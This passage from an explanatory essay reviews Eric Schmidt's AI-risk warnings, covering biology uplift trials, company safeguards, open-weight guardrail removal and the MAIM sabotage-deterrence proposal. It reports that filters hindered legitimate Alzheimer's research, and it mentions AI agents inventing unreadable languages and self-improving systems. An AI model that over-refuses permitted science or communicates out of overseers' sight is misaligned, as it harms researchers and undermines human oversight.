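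Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI might have halved or doubled the chance of success.

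The partial results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and significant, although this was one of many comparisons. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

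### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Models can score high on written tests and still produce weak results at the bench, partly because even models that beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test made many mistakes. A model that scores 44% gets more than half of the questions wrong. An expert may notice bad advice, but a novice will probably order the wrong materials and lose a week. The trial's chat logs fit this explanation, since the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents.

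A test question also describes the problem, includes the relevant facts and requires only one answer. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which detail matters, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. Errors also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The whole procedure would then work on about 11% of attempts. Small gains still deserve attention, because raising each step to 85% would bring the total to about 20%.

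AI helps novices far more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of digital tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This result measures the accuracy of their answers, not whether they could complete experiments.

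The trial's result may already be out of date. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported on SecureBio and RAND's study of the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that bad advice was one of the barriers, so the novices' clumsiness does not fully explain the result, and that models from 2026 give correct advice more often. If so, the models' mistakes were part of what protected the world in 2025, and developers are steadily removing them. It would still take a new trial to show whether novices can act on the better advice.

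Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They work for SecureBio, which exists to reduce this risk, but they have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial gives their argument limited support. Most participants who persisted learned to grow cells, with or without AI, but very few completed the whole sequence.

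### The companies' safeguards

AI companies added protections before the laboratory results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons. The protections included filters that check questions and answers during a conversation, and tighter security against theft of the model. In July OpenAI took similar steps for ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "high" biological capability. Both companies described these steps as precautions and said they had no definite proof of the danger.

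The filters can hinder legitimate scientists. Claude Fable 5 passes some biology questions to a weaker model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a complaint that this hampered work on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that the stronger model had handled 95% of cases in its testing and that the company was working to reduce the errors. The safeguards protect only the companies' own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, which is the problem Schmidt raised in his remark about USB sticks.

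### Has AI crossed a biological threshold?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview published on 29 September 2026 that "we crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year." Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports Gates's reasoning that only nation states could once design a new pathogen, but small groups with the latest AI tools now can too.

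The public evidence makes Gates's claim plausible for the design stage but leaves it unproven for everything after that. AI has designed working bacterial viruses, and AI agents outperform typical experts at some of the digital work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that, if the wording of its own higher threshold is taken "at face value", "many models already" give significant help towards novel biological or chemical weapons. But that threshold is worded so loosely that meeting it does not show a small group could succeed. The 2025 virus designers were specialists in a well-equipped laboratory, and no public study shows a small group of non-specialists designing a new human pathogen with AI, let alone making one. Gates may have seen evidence that is not public.

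### Attacks and plots so far

No death from an AI-assisted biological attack appears to be on the public record. The closest thing to a warning sign is Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and that Anthropic blocked the conversations. Such research can also have an innocent purpose, so these cases don't prove that there were five plots. They do suggest that trained scientists may matter more than the beginners whom most uplift studies recruit. Foiled plots are harder to count than deaths, since police and intelligence agencies don't disclose everything they stop.

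The absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety, because biological attacks were very rare before AI. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Three and a half years without a death is roughly what one would expect even if AI had made such attacks considerably easier.

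## What Schmidt has said and proposed since

Schmidt continued to warn about software flaws and biology, but he added other dangers and gave dates for some of them. He also came to want more from governments than he had in May 2023.

### Putting dates on the danger

In October 2023 he spoke at Harvard about "extreme risks". Harvard Gazette (2023) reports that he meant massive loss of life if OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had no guardrails. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, apparently an account of the same talk, puts the threshold at more than 10,000 deaths.

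In November, Schmidt warned of a different danger from the one he had described in London, where he feared the people behind the harm AI might do. At an event held by the news site Axios, he said that guardrails "aren't enough" and that AI could endanger humanity within five to ten years, as Axios (2023) reported. MeriTalk's fuller account shows that this date referred to computers that "set their own objective function", meaning that they choose their own goals. Until then, he said, "we're going to be fine for some years", because many clever people with plenty of money were paying attention. He added that, for now, a person was behind any harm an AI system did. The Hill's headline, *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years*, gave only the lower end of his range.

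Schmidt proposed an international panel of experts, like the one on climate change, to tell governments what AI can do. He noted that it took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree a treaty on nuclear tests, and said "we don't have that kind of time". He also said that the industry's senior engineers now wanted regulation, though six months earlier he had complained about governments regulating too soon.

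On 24 January 2024, eight months after his warning in London, Schmidt spoke at a forum held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's announcement omits the year, but an account by Patricia Jaworek, who directs its nuclear policy programme, mentions President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Schmidt was "quite convinced" that the next decade would bring "the possibility of extreme risk events". Although he sounded certain, he was forecasting only a possibility. He now worried that malicious people would use openly published models to make deadly pathogens. He also proposed a "no-surprise" treaty, under which countries would not test powerful systems in secret, because a rival that detected a secret test might react to it.

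### The "five years" interview

On 14 November 2024 the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released a long interview with Schmidt. Sherrer (2024), in *Former Google CEO AI Warning*, reported it under a headline that included "Global Catastrophe in 5 Years", which Schmidt did not predict. In the transcript published as Metacast's *Ex Google CEO* (2024), he expected "two or three more turns of the crank", meaning new generations of models, within five years. He thought each generation would be two to four times as capable as the last, and that together they would make AI 50 or 100 times more powerful. His arithmetic is loose, since two or three such steps multiply to between 4 and 64.

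He then listed the dangers of such systems, starting with cyberattacks and biology, but did not say when any disaster might happen. When the host asked whether AI might end humanity, he said no, because it would take more than one horrific pandemic to kill everyone. He said his biggest fear was that people would adopt AI too slowly to improve schools and health care.

Schmidt said in the interview that "raw" models, before companies add guardrails, could already carry out zero-day attacks as well as people or better. That went beyond the public evidence, as Google's researchers had only just announced the first SQLite flaw their agent had found. Schmidt may have known of unpublished results, and Claude Mythos Preview made the claim look reasonable about a year and a half later.

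Schmidt also said the problem would be manageable if only a few heavily guarded sites had the most powerful systems, because governments could then work out how to deter one another and stop the systems from spreading. But he said there would be "a very serious proliferation problem, which is not yet solved" if the systems were easy to copy and terrorists could get them.

A month later he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He wanted somebody with a "hand on the plug" and said that government had a role (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). On the podcast he had described warning signs, such as AI agents inventing a language people cannot read. A company might be able to shut down a system in its own data centre, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands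 of people have downloaded.

By February 2025 he was again talking mainly about human misuse. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, which he said created "a problem of proliferation", according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He then told the BBC that North Korea, Iran or Russia might misuse AI, and described a "Bin Laden scenario" in which an evil person uses it for a biological attack, but this time he gave no date. In 2023 he had used bin Laden as an example of someone spreading misinformation. IBTimes UK's *AI in the Wrong Hands?* reports that he wanted governments to oversee AI companies and limit exports of advanced chips, but thought Europe's heavier rules would drive the technology elsewhere.

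### Superintelligence Strategy

Schmidt made his most detailed proposals in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper covers both terrorists' misuse of AI and superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It recommends that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

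The argument for deterrence starts with a government whose rival is close to building a superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. Either outcome gives the government a strong reason to stop the project, and the paper argues that it could. Its agents could tamper with the training data, its hackers could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort its missiles could destroy the building. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war's mutual assured destruction.

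Schmidt described zero-day vulnerabilities as a danger in London, but the paper also treats them as a means of deterrence. It suggests measuring deterrence by the number of critical ones that could disable a major AI project. This is in tension with protecting the public, because a government that keeps a flaw secret for sabotage leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed.

Terrorists are harder to deter, so the paper proposes keeping the technology from them. Governments would track chips and "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Companies would guard their models' weights (the trained parameters needed to run them) well enough to stop a rich terrorist group, though not a superpower. They would also check the identity of customers who want help with sensitive biology. Government experts would test the guardrails, and developers would be partly liable if someone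 used their models to cause great harm. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence, but AI developers would not, because most agencies probably could not keep up with the technology, according to the paper.

To compete, the United States and its allies would build more drones and make more AI chips at home, since they depend heavily on Taiwan for chips.

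Critics have mostly attacked the deterrence argument, mainly because it lacks a clear line that nobody may cross. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack crosses such a line. Progress towards superintelligence is more gradual, and it can happen in data centres that also run ordinary services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to spy on the work and sabotage it. A misjudged attack could also start a war, although *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that an unrestrained race would raise that risk too.

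Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival, so the task is to make the situation more stable. The original paper had suggested ways to do this, including agreed steps of escalation and inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. It also denied advocating attacks.

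The reply is convincing about why states might attack, but less convincing about when they would. Inspections could help with that, yet the same paper dismisses a treaty to pause AI development partly because nobody could verify it. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. That might work between two cautious governments with good intelligence, but a frightened government might attack before any inspection took place.

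### Claude, open weights and a lone attacker

In October 2025, at the Sifted Summit, a technology conference, Schmidt said there was evidence that people could hack models, "closed or open", to remove their guardrails. Mousicos (2025), in *Former Google CEO Warns About AI Hacking Vulnerabilities*, reports that he also called AI "underhyped". Schmidt's phrase "closed or open" understates the difference between the two, because a company can still block someone who attacks a closed model.

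He made this distinction himself in a talk in Washington that appeared online in May 2026. The transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), is machine-made and seems to be a translation, since it gives American costs in yen, so it can be used for his argument but not for his exact words. He described Claude as the first of a series of very powerful models that could carry out cyberattacks. He was more worried about Chinese models with published weights, because someone could take one and add more dangerous abilities. He argued that the police know whom to call when a company runs the model, but that a single malicious person with an open-weight model could become a new kind of terrorist. He wanted governments and companies to agree on limits, though he expected each side to be tempted to break the agreement once it had something better.

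Schmidt was more cheerful about business that autumn. He told Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI could remove much of the "coordination tax" of endless meetings, as Fore (2026) reports in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*. In November he complained that his industry markets its benefits terribly and talks only about the negatives. TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits* replied that people can appreciate ChatGPT and still dislike what comes with it. Schmidt himself had talked about the negatives for years, and in July he had joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in warning that AI could reshape the world economy, according to Sunil (2026) in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*.

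### Do chips play the part of uranium?

In London, Schmidt said that the scarcity of uranium had kept humanity alive and that he saw no similar scarcity in AI. The 2025 paper treated chips as the equivalent scarce resource. By May 2026 he thought that American limits on China's access to chips had become less effective, because Chinese engineers were getting good results from weaker hardware. He estimated that China was within six months of the leading American models, whereas a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years behind. He now considered money the real constraint, since a large data centre costs tens of billions of dollars.

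Chips and money limit who can train a leading model, but they do much less to limit who can use one after its developer publishes the weights. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a user can rent the hardware. In this respect chips are more like an enrichment plant than like uranium, because they restrict who can make the dangerous thing. But unlike a country that gives away uranium, a developer that gives away a model still has it.

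Developers may achieve little by removing dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with enough hardware can now try to train the missing material back in.

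A high test score doesn't prove that a model could carry out a real attack, such as one on a hospital, and open-weight models also help defenders and safety researchers. But for cyberattacks, Schmidt's original point that AI has no equivalent of uranium holds up better than the hope, expressed in his paper, that chips could serve as one. Limits on chips may still delay the spread of the best abilities by some months, which is useful if maintainers fix their software in that time. The need for laboratory work still limits biological attacks.

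### His forecast about an American regulator

Schmidt said in London that the United States was unlikely to create a new AI regulator, and so far it has not. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, but the institute tested models by agreement with the companies and had no regulatory power.

The main federal arrangement in late 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord, hosted by the government, is close to the "agreement among the key players" that Schmidt wanted in May 2023, but weaker than the mandatory testing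 and liability in his 2025 paper.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Passing it would prove Schmidt wrong, but Congress has not done so.

### His interests

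Schmidt stands to gain a great deal from AI. Fore puts his fortune at $66 billion and reports that he owns about 1% of Anthropic. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), so a 1% stake would have been worth about $17.5 billion. In his May talk he said he had a company in Ukraine and had built several data-centre businesses. He also runs the rocket company Relativity Space and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which campaigns for American technological strength. His family's foundation helps to fund NPR, which disclosed this when it interviewed him.

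Critics of the industry argue that its warnings also serve as advertising, because a model that can break into any computer sounds worth buying, and that strict rules would hurt small competitors most. Some of Schmidt's positions do fit his interests. Restricting open-weight models would help companies such as Anthropic that sell access to closed ones, and he has urged the American military to buy more drones while owning a business in a country at war. Those interests are a reason for investors to discount his praise in the Norges Bank interview, where, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he said that AI was not a bubble and that Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had.

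Schmidt's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false. People with no stake in his fortune can check whether AI finds unknown software flaws, and the maintainers of Firefox and PHP have had to repair flaws it found. His interests matter more when outsiders cannot check his claims, as with his 2024 remark about unreleased models, and when he proposes remedies. Evidence that AI can find software flaws does not by itself show that the United States should build more drones or that Anthropic's competitors should stop publishing model weights.
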